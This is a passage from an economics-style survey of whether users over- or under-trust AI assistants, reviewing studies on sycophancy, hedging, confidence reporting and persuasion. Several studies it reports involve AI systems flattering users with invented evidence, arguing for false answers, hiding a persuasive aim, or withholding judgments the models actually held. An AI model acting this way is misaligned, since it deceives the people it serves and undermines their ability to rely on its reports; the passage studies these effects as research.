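Calvano and colleagues' running example, a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts, comes close to meeting all of these conditions. The platform and the host both want the room to earn money, even if they disagree somewhat about the best price. A suggested price takes a second to read. The host soon sees whether the room has been let, and the algorithm gets the same data, so it can learn from bookings rather than from the host's opinion of its advice. Babbling is unlikely to last in such a setting. A coding assistant is in a similar position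 for errors that show up as soon as the program runs.

The timing belt example meets only some of these conditions. The assistant may well want what the driver wants, and a one-line verdict is easy to read. But once she replaces the belt, the truth about the old one can't shape her habits or the assistant's training. If an assistant gains whenever the user acts or pays attention, whatever the truth is, equilibrium refinements and learning help even less, and only a disincentive to lie that is larger than that gain would help.

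Users who cannot check answers may still benefit from those who can. If a company trains its assistant on feedback from mechanics who ask the same questions as drivers, the drivers get the same answers as the mechanics, as long as the assistant cannot tell the two groups apart.

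## The case that users believe too much, not too little

A babbling equilibrium requires that the assistant's answers carry no information and that users know this and ignore them. If most users believe what they read, uninformative answers lead to confident mistakes instead, and users who cannot check the answers may keep making those mistakes.

### Why a believed answer is not babbling

Suppose the assistant in the belt example gains 1 whenever the driver acts, and it marks every answer as sound although only six in ten are right. A driver who knows the marks convey nothing ignores the answers, but one who believes the marks acts every time and loses 0.2 per answer on average, while the assistant gains 1.

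The trusting driver's beliefs do not match the assistant's strategy, so the outcome is not an equilibrium in the standard sense, babbling or otherwise. She thinks a marked answer is certain to be right, when the true probability is 0.6, and she would do better to ignore it. She could learn this only from results, which she never sees, so her mistake can last as long as an equilibrium would.

Trusting users also change the assistant's incentives. If the assistant shares their interests, it gains by telling them the truth because they act on it, and their trust helps to end babbling. If it gains whenever users act, whether or not its answers are sound, it has a reason to call every answer sound as soon as a few users believe it. Wary users then ignore its answers, as they would under babbling, and trusting users bear the losses.

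A credulous receiver takes messages at their literal meaning, whatever the sender's motives. A cursed receiver makes a subtler mistake, which the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin described in 2005. She knows how often the sender uses each message overall, but she underestimates how much its choice of message depends on what it knows. If χ measures the size of this mistake, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete one, her belief after a message is

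(1 − χ) × (the belief that Bayes' rule gives) + χ × (her belief before the message)

Suppose an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, and hedges 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. A hedged answer is right only half the time. The driver needs to be two-thirds sure before acting, so she should ignore it. If χ is above 0.56, her belief stays above two-thirds and she acts on the hedged answer anyway.

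At χ = 1, cheap talk doesn't change a user's beliefs at all. Cursedness therefore makes her too trusting only if she already trusted the assistant, or if it gives her evidence. When a cursed user reads a true fact, she doesn't ask why the assistant chose that fact and left out others.

### Five conversations with an unreliable adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers.

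The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the team measured how often participants adopted its answer. Participants who received feedback were told the correct answer after each conversation.

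| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Adviser right 100% of the time | Right 50% | Right 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisers | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisers | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about. Changing a near-guess loses little on average, so the high figures there are not very alarming. The third experiment, with 420 participants, was a harder test. It used the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, participants followed the previously helpful model 67 per cent of the time and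 the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

An adviser that is always wrong on two-choice questions is still informative, because anyone who knew its record could pick the other answer. The adviser that was right half the time is closer to a babbling sender. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, participants adopted that adviser's answer 88 per cent of the time.

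Participants noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with participants who received no feedback, they gave way 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. But resisting some of its false claims did not make them rely on it less in the fifth conversation. They judged individual claims without drawing the conclusion about the model's reliability that they needed to discount its advice.

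Of the 386 participants in the fourth experiment, 263 made decisions and the rest served as human advisers. Across all conversations, decision-makers followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. They were not told which kind they had, but 94 per cent of those with an AI recognised it. The quality of the arguments may explain more of the gap between the two rates than trust in AI does. The human advisers often knew little about the questions, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. In the third experiment, participants who saw only a one-line hint that they knew came from an AI adopted its answer 17 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent after a conversation.

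Users relied heavily on AI advisers from the first conversation, and their reliance fell mainly when feedback showed that the advisers had been wrong. A good record increased reliance only slightly, partly because it was already so high.

These models were trying to persuade, which an ordinary assistant usually is not, and each participant had only five short conversations in one sitting. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, so participants may not have tried hard. However, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar failure when accuracy was rewarded. Its AI's advice was almost always wrong but still made people less willing to admit that they did not know.

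### A user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her

Better reasoning might seem to be the cure. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea by simulating users who always apply Bayes' rule correctly. The simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example that a vaccine is safe or that it is dangerous, and at first considers them equally likely. A conversation has 100 rounds, each with four steps:

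1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim with the probability that she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6.
3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters her by reporting whatever best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. She revises her belief in light of the report.

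Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever becomes 99 per cent sure of the false claim. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π.

A naive user assumes that the chatbot never flatters. When it always flatters (π = 1), its reports depend only on what she has just said, so they contain no more information about the vaccine than messages in a babbling equilibrium would. She believes them anyway, and half of these conversations end in a spiral. Even when the chatbot flatters only 10% of the time (π = 0.1), spirals are significantly more common than when it never does.

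An informed user knows that the chatbot may flatter her, and she estimates how often it does so (π) while she learns about the vaccine. If π is close to 1, she usually works this out, ignores the reports and remains unsure, much as she would under babbling. Moderate flattery is more dangerous. When π is between 0.1 and 0.5, she still falls into spirals more often than she would with an impartial chatbot, because enough of the reports are genuine to make listening worthwhile.

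Forcing the chatbot to report only true evidence reduces the naive user's risk but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. A naive user who overlooks this choice makes the cursed receiver's mistake. For the informed user, a flattering chatbot that reports only true evidence is more dangerous than one that invents it. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because careful selection is harder to detect.

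The informed user's risk is small, though. Ville's inequality limits how often a Bayesian with a correct model can become sure of something false. Averaged over the values of π that she considers equally likely, her chance of ever reaching 99 per cent confidence in the false claim is at most 1 in 99. The bound does not apply to the naive user, because her model of the chatbot is wrong. Knowing how the chatbot behaves removes most of the danger, but Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very low rate would affect many people if a billion use chatbots.

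Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a similar problem with real users. Suppose an assistant picks examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user just named. The examples look exactly as she expected when averaged over the hypotheses she might have named, so her beliefs get no closer to the truth on average. But each user becomes surer of the hypothesis she named.

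In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers were even. Participants named a hypothesis in each of three rounds, and a chatbot supplied new sequences. Only 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, compared with 29.5 per cent of those given random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

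### Hedges that users follow

People respond to hedges, sometimes more than they should. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people read recorded exchanges from a puzzle game and say whether they would accept each move. In the game, a person who can see the target pattern but not the AI's board describes a piece, and an AI model picks one from 24 similar pieces. The AI had chosen the right piece in only about 36 per cent of the recorded moves.

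| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and well-aimed hedges | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

The original messages did not help participants tell right moves from wrong ones, yet participants put the chance that a move was right at 78 per cent on average. This is nearly a pure case of an answer that is believed but uninformative. A precise description helped because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for.

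The researchers used their knowledge of the correct pieces to aim the hedges well, adding them to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Compared with the description alone, this cut acceptance of wrong moves from 57 to 36 per cent and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. Even so, only slightly more than half of the moves that participants accepted were right.

The other hedges appeared whenever the AI spread its stated belief over many pieces. They were only weakly related to errors, since 69 per cent of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64 per cent of all moves. Participants still heeded them, accepting 49 per cent of right moves that carried one of these hedges, compared with 87 per cent of the same moves without it. Across all right moves, acceptance fell from 79 to 60 per cent, though with around 42 people in each group this difference was not statistically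 significant. Participants apparently could not tell a useful hedge from a nearly useless one, so people can be too quick to believe an assistant's doubts as well as its claims. These figures do not measure how well hedges track errors in ordinary answers.

A larger study found much weaker reactions to caveats. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers carried a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or a sentence of caution. Participants rated the answers' accuracy on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong drug answer recommended a starting dose five times too high.

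Users interpret "confidence" differently, which is part of the difficulty. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, which would make her less likely to check it herself.

### What makes people discount the source

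Telling users that a message comes from an AI has almost no effect on how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and it made no significant difference whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

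Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, also found that an AI label did not reduce persuasion in live conversations, but that showing people the chatbot's instructions did. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to hide that aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

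The AI label gave participants no new information, since at least 98 per cent of every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. The instructions revealed the sender's goal, which in a cheap-talk game determines how far the receiver should believe the sender. Participants still gave the chatbot's claims some weight, and they may have been right to, because an advocate can supply useful facts. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's purpose, method and concealment together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The effect might also fade if people saw such notices every day.

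Some users discount advice for reasons that have little to do with its source. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned how well they had done. When the AI advised on every decision, people who rated their own financial skill highly switched to its recommendation 38 per cent of the time in the last two decisions, compared with 73 per cent for the others.

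The self-rated experts accepted less advice as they made more decisions, which Wolczynski and colleagues attribute to the effort of repeatedly weighing recommendations against their own judgement. This is some of the best evidence for the inattention that the babbling argument relies on, because people started to ignore an adviser that had done nothing wrong. But the result probably exaggerates the harm of ignoring advice. Each decision had two good options, and the AI sometimes recommended one to people who had already chosen the other, so they lost nothing by refusing.

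In another group, the AI gave no advice on two of the earlier decisions. Self-rated experts then accepted later advice 53 per cent of the time instead of 38, while the others accepted it slightly less often, 68 per cent of the time instead of 73. Participants had read that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but the experimenters chose the silent decisions at random. The silences were therefore unrelated to the quality of the advice, yet they made the self-rated experts, who were the most sceptical users, more receptive to it.

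### Stated distrust and actual behaviour

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95 per cent said they check answers sometimes but not always. Studies that observed users found less checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time on every chatbot platform, and they remained satisfied with the answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 42 per cent of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one.

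These figures do not necessarily contradict the survey. The most common check people reported was looking for information elsewhere online, which a count of clicks would miss. Someone who checks one answer in ten can also truthfully claim to check sometimes. Experiments that measured both attitudes and behaviour in the same people give stronger evidence of a gap between the two.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the adviser that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 per cent adopted its answer in the final conversation. In the second, which gave participants no feedback, they correctly reported that the helpful adviser had made fewer errors than the unhelpful one, but followed both equally often. Asking users whether they distrust an assistant is therefore a poor way to find out whether they discount its answers. Chandra and colleagues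 mention two reported cases in which users suspected that their chatbots were flattering them and still became more delusional.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people who checked more citations trusted the answers less, though distrust may have led them to check. When participants checked citations that were random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. But attention alone may not be enough to catch bad citations. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no evidence that people noticed invalid references, even when they spent more time and effort on the answer.

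### Which users discount, and on which tasks

Quick feedback has the clearest effect. In Warren and colleagues' study, the small differences between confidence and source indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. A coding assistant whose program crashes is therefore much more likely to lose its users' trust than one that gives bad advice about timing belts.

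People who already have a firm view are also harder to mislead. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they estimated that participants who were 50 per cent confident were about equally likely to accept a true or a false argument from an AI, while those who were 90 per cent confident were 17 percentage points more likely to accept the true one. But confidence is an unreliable defence, because 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

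The evidence on expertise is mixed. Wolczynski and colleagues' self-rated experts often rejected good advice, whereas in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who claimed expertise in a subject resisted persuasion no better than others. Only 3 per cent of the expertise ratings in those experiments were "advanced", so they are weak evidence about real specialists. Both results fit the idea that feeling expert makes people use advice less without making them better at spotting bad advice. In Jones and colleagues' data, enjoying effortful thinking protected people more consistently than claimed expertise did, though the effect was modest.

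How accurate people think an answer is depends slightly on its subject. Warren and colleagues' participants rated medical answers about 0.14 points out of 5 less accurate than answers about plants or physics, whichever indicator they saw. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* suggests that the stakes help determine whether advice replaces a person's judgement or only informs it.

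The driver with the timing belt has few of these reasons to discount what the assistant says. She is unsure of the answer herself, has no sign of the assistant's motives and never learns whether its answer was right. The experiments suggest that she would probably believe the assistant, even though the babbling argument seems most natural for users like her, who cannot verify anything.

Users learn from feedback to discount a poor assistant, but the same feedback would let them notice if it improved. Babbling can therefore last only if users have lost trust and cannot easily regain it. That could happen if a driver saw an assistant make obvious errors in arithmetic and then ignored its advice about cars, or if she grew tired of reading its answers. Jones and colleagues did not test the first possibility, because their participants received feedback after every conversation or not at all.

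## How much of what assistants know reaches their answers

Whether users should believe an assistant or ignore it depends on how much information its answers carry, and this is the first point on which the three views differ. If uninformative answers are self-sustaining, an assistant's wording should have little to do with what it knows, whereas if informative answers prevail, they should contain most of what it knows. The view that users believe too much fits either finding, but belief does more harm when the answers convey little.

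Studies from 2026 seem to disagree, partly because they measured different things. In one, language models revealed far more information than a strategic sender would. In another, they recognised that nearly all of the research questions were new but often failed to tell the person asking. In a third, the models' hedges barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Three measures of informativeness

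Mutual information compares a reader's uncertainty before and after a message. Uncertainty here means entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information is

*I* = *H*(state) − average *H*(state | message)

and dividing it by *H*(state) gives a score from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. Take the assistant that is right six times in ten and hedges 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. Before reading the reply, the user's uncertainty about whether the answer is right is 0.97 bits. An unhedged answer lowers it to 0.59 bits and a hedged one to 0.85, an average of 0.70. The wording therefore removes 0.27 bits, or 28 per cent of her uncertainty.

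AUROC measures how well a signal ranks answers. If one picks a wrong answer and a right answer at random, it is the probability that the wrong one carries the stronger hedge, with ties counted as half. When an answer is simply hedged or not, this works out as

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2

The same assistant has an AUROC of 0.8. An assistant that adds a caveat to every answer, or to none, scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so a model that claimed 99 per cent confidence in every right answer and 98 per cent in every wrong one would score a perfect 1. Calibration is a separate property, which requires that answers given with 70 per cent confidence be right 70 per cent of the time. An assistant that is right six times in ten and always claims 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is babbling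 because its stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Neither score shows whether the assistant knew more than it said. A hedge with an AUROC of 0.5 could come from a model that cannot recognise its errors or from one that can but words all its answers alike. To separate the two, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) compares a model's ordinary answer with a separate judgment by the same model on the same question. The reporting gap is the share of questions on which the model makes a particular judgment when it has to choose, minus the share on which its ordinary answer plainly states that judgment.

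### The truth plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used mutual information to score eight models in the Crawford–Sobel game. They divided the range of possible states, from 0 to 1, into 20 equal bins and measured how well a receiver could recover the bin from the message. These are the averages without any hint about strategy, next to the most that theory allows in equilibrium:

| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Models' score | Ratio |
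|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B because 16 per cent of its messages broke the required format. The messages conveyed less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but stayed close to full revelation. At a bias of 0.12, where a strategic sender could credibly say only which of two intervals contained the number, the models typically reported the true number plus 0.12.

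That policy is not an equilibrium, but vagueness would not have helped the sender either. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program fitted to pairs of messages and true numbers, so it learned to subtract the bias. With such a receiver and a bias of 0.12, a fully revealing sender loses 0.0144 on average, compared with 0.0496 if it names only the equilibrium's intervals and 0.0977 if it babbles. Vagueness loses more because the receiver's errors hurt the sender too. Adding a bit more to the number in a single message would have helped the sender, but the program would have learned to undo a general policy of adding more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore conclude that their results do not show what these models would do where vagueness helps the sender.

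The result also depends on the user having learned to correct for the bias the assistant adds. A trusting user who took the reported number at face value would do what the assistant wanted, losing 0.0144 while the assistant lost nothing. Adding the bias is therefore the assistant's ideal policy with a trusting user and is harmless with an experienced one. The models had no information about which kind of user they faced.

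When given a hint about the number of intervals in the equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. No model did this without the hint. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the reason, because the reasoning models correctly identified both sides' preferred actions in 41 of 45 tests outside the game. The hint made the sender worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

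It is less clear that the models worked the intervals out. In a further test, the prompt called for two more intervals than the theory allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored this and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2 per cent and otherwise tended to send labels such as "Interval 9". GPT-5.5 may have been applying a formula from its training data, which very probably includes the solution to this standard example.

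### A reading error that looked like babbling

The first analysis of these messages gave very different results. The program that played the receiver took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from that number to the true state. This worked while the models sent bare numbers. After the hint, they sent a mixture of formats, and the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51.

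At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated intervals from the exact seven-part equilibrium in 80 per cent of its messages, but the program gave it a score of 0.17 and detected only two intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the raw text with the theoretical intervals, without any fitted receiver. When they decoded each format separately, the score rose to 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53, and the number of detected intervals rose to six. Another version of the receiver used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. It could not recover the value of a written figure, so it scored nearly full revelation as close to babbling.

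A low score can therefore result from a poor reader rather than an empty message. Likewise, a user who misunderstands an assistant's conventions may gain as little from informative answers as from boilerplate. But the experiment made informative answers easy to give. The prompt included the true number and called for one short message about it, whereas an assistant advising on a timing belt has to work out an answer, judge how reliable it is, and decide which of many things to mention.

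### New research questions that sound half answered

Zyskind's experiment is closer to ordinary use. A researcher describes a question and asks whether anyone has already studied it. The 40 test questions came from highly rated papers that were accepted at a 2026 conference on language modelling and were not public before July 2026. The models searched for related work, but the search excluded the papers that answered the questions. In a new session, each model then received the papers it had found and had to answer yes or no, with a probability.

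Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, classified the ordinary answers. They counted an answer as open only if it plainly said that the question was unstudied and its description of earlier work was consistent with that. They counted an answer as hedged if it called the question partly studied, or called it open while suggesting that others had done most of the work.

| System | Judged unstudied | Plainly said so | Gap in points |
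|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

In one case, GPT-6-Sol told the researcher that others had substantially studied her question, though her exact setting might still be open. In a separate judgment, it answered that they had not, and put the chance of an earlier study at 30 per cent.

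A model that always answered no would score perfectly on these 40 questions, so the judgments alone are weak evidence. Zyskind therefore built a second set from published papers, pairing each question a paper had answered with versions that changed one or two core parts, such as the method or the outcome, and for which searches found no answering study. On a sample from this set and questions about real and invented names, the six systems' judgments were 89 to 99 per cent accurate, with studied and open questions weighted equally.

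The models were much plainer about studied questions. When they had the answering paper, between 88 and 100 per cent of their ordinary answers clearly said that someone had already done the work. They were less clear about open questions that resembled a published one. Replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic cut the share of hedged answers from 61 to 33 per cent, while the share of questions that the models judged open fell only slightly, from 97 to 91 per cent.

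Much of the hedging came from systems overstating what the cited papers had done. On the conference questions, three of the systems described a cited paper as a near match 43 times. In an independent check, GPT-6-Astra rejected 34 of these descriptions, and the systems that wrote them rejected 31 of the 34 when they had to compare the paper with the question separately. The check is weaker because GPT-6-Astra was also one of the three systems. Leaving out its own answers makes little difference, since the other two rejected 25 of their 28 wrong descriptions.

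### What a reader could infer from the hedge

A hedge on an open question may still be informative if the assistant doesn't hedge on studied ones. Zyskind's results for GPT-6-Astra cover 40 studied questions and 40 open variants of them, with the relevant papers supplied. Astra called all 40 studied questions studied. It hedged on 70 per cent of the open ones and plainly described the other 30 per cent as open. Anyone who knew that Astra hedged only on open questions could therefore have classified all 80 correctly. The mutual information between the questions' true status and the type of answer was at its maximum, even though most answers about open questions were unclear when read alone. Astra did slightly worse in its separate judgments, where it called 5 per cent of the open questions studied.

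This resembles adding the bias in the Crawford–Sobel game, because the wording distorts the truth in a regular way that an experienced reader could correct. That correction fails, however, when the model lacks the decisive paper. Without it, Astra described 45 per cent of the studied questions as studied, 12 per cent in hedged terms and 42 per cent as open. To interpret an answer, a researcher would need to know whether the model had the paper, and if she could tell, she would hardly need the assistant.

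Zyskind also gave the answers to other AI models, which acted as readers and advised on whether to pursue the project. They recommended dropping it after only one of 240 answers, so they usually understood that the question was open. But they advised explaining how the project differed from earlier work after 84 per cent of the answers that did not plainly say the question was open, compared with 23 per cent of those that did. No human researchers took part, so the effect on real decisions is unknown.

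### Why better models showed a larger gap

Across 22 models that received identical papers, a public index of capability had a correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy of the separate judgments and 0.81 with the reporting gap. Part of the correlation with the gap is almost automatic, because weaker models sometimes misjudge open questions as studied, which leaves them less knowledge to withhold and can even make the gap negative. But more capable models also stated less on the conference questions, where capability had a correlation of −0.75 with the share of plainly open answers. The correlation with the gap is less certain among the 16 current models, at 0.59 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.89.

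Better models recalled more of the source papers, but the link between capability and the gap remained after Zyskind accounted for this.

The missing information was easy to recover. Zyskind built a new answer from a template. It gave the model's own yes-or-no judgment first, then used the model's separate check of the closest paper to explain what that paper left unanswered. This raised the share of plainly open answers from 8 to 95 per cent for Astra. Across the six systems, all given the same papers, the share rose from 52 to 92 per cent, matching the share of questions they had judged open. When the models were only told to begin with their judgment, the share was just 63 per cent, because the discussion that followed still made the question sound partly answered.

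Nearly all of the questions concerned machine learning, and a search can miss an earlier study. The classification of answers is also debatable. The two AI classifiers initially agreed on 78 per cent of the ordinary answers to conference questions with supplied papers. Some answers they counted as hedged may have been sensible advice, since researchers who ask about earlier work usually want to hear about close competitors as well as exact matches. That could explain part of the gap, but not the cases where the models misdescribed cited papers and then corrected themselves.

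A similar gap appears when users mention something false in passing. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true, while others came from a student or professor who mentioned it and wanted search terms or papers. Models generally objected less often in the second case, where 65 per cent of responses contained some objection. These responses averaged 47 lines, only two or three of which contained the objection. After reading an indirect objection, English-speaking participants rated the false statement inaccurate only 29 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent after an explicit correction, so even explicit corrections often went unnoticed.

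### Hedges that nobody asked for

In both of these experiments, the models had something definite to report about the world, but users also need to know when an answer is likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined whether models reveal this without being asked. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Nemotron 3 Super and two versions of Gemma. Each question had a complete version and one that left out the main thing it referred to. For example, a question about a named chief's tribe became a question about "this chief".

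The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 34 per cent of the incomplete questions, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the complete ones. A request for clarification was therefore fairly informative about whether the question was complete. When the models answered incomplete questions anyway, their error rate rose from 39 to 52 per cent, but only 27 of these 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

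The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, a small but real difference. Using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones gives a calculated AUROC of 0.57. Sadi and colleagues, who also distinguished plain statements from emphatic ones, report 0.56. The models hedged 27 per cent of their wrong guesses about incomplete questions and 22 per cent of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

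Gemma 4 31B left 61 per cent of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 83 per cent. The test settings probably kept hedges rare, since the prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and the models did little or no reasoning before they replied. Words such as "likely" and "generally" did not count as hedges, and the raters agreed only moderately on the wording until they reread the definitions and scored it again. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. The study also compared wording with the truth, not with what the models knew, so the models may have left some wrong answers unhedged because they could not detect the errors.

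### What such a hedge is worth

The value of these hedges depends on how sure the user must be before acting. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 59.8 per cent of unhedged answers were right, compared with 36 per cent of hedged ones. Based on the published rates, about 17 per cent of answers were hedged, and 55.7 per cent of all answers were right.

Suppose a user gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses *L* by acting on a wrong one. She should act if the probability that the answer is right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). Her average payoff per question is then:

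| Loss from a wrong answer | Certainty she needs | Without reading hedges | Reading hedges | Gain from hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one-third | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | one-half | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 2 | two-thirds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The driver with the timing belt needs to be two-thirds sure. Neither hedged nor unhedged answers make her that sure, so she ignores both, as she would if the assistant were babbling. A user who needs to be half sure acts only on the unhedged answers. She gains 0.05 by not acting on the hedged ones, which make up 17 per cent of answers and would lose her 0.28 on average if she acted on them. A user who needs to be only one-third sure acts on both kinds, so the hedge doesn't affect her decision either.

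These hedges therefore matter only to users who need to be between 36 and 60 per cent sure that an answer is right. Even for the user in the middle row, whose payoff would rise from 0.11 to 0.56 under complete candour, they supply about a ninth of that improvement. In terms of mutual information, seeing whether the answer is hedged removes around 2 per cent of her uncertainty about whether it is right.

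Hedges are weak signals of error in some models besides these five, but not in all. *MRI-Eval* (2026) analysed 5,460 free-text answers by four models to questions about magnetic resonance imaging and found no reliable relationship between hedging and errors, with an AUROC of about 0.50. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a stronger relationship in a system whose answers mark some claims as true "as far as I know". A version based on Qwen was right about such claims 80 per cent of the time when it expressed confidence, 42 per cent after phrases such as "I believe", and 28 per cent after "not sure" or "possibly".

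A user who needed to be two-thirds sure could gain about 0.10 per question on average by acting on the confident claims. But only a quarter of the claims were confident. Another two-thirds had no wording that indicated the model's confidence, and 59 per cent of those were right.

### Asking for a number

Assistants can reveal much more of what they know when explicitly asked for their confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for short answers to trivia questions, each with a numerical confidence. These confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5.

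These figures come from 99 questions, of which one model got nine wrong and the other eight. Because the models were right more than 90 per cent of the time, the driver would do well to act on every answer, and the stated confidence would matter mainly to users with more to lose. The stated confidence also depended on how the models were asked for it. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

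Smaller models do less well. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that such models gave nearly every answer the highest confidence, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.68. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several signals in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, a model's internal probabilities for the options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, verbal hedges requested in the prompt, and finally stated percentages.

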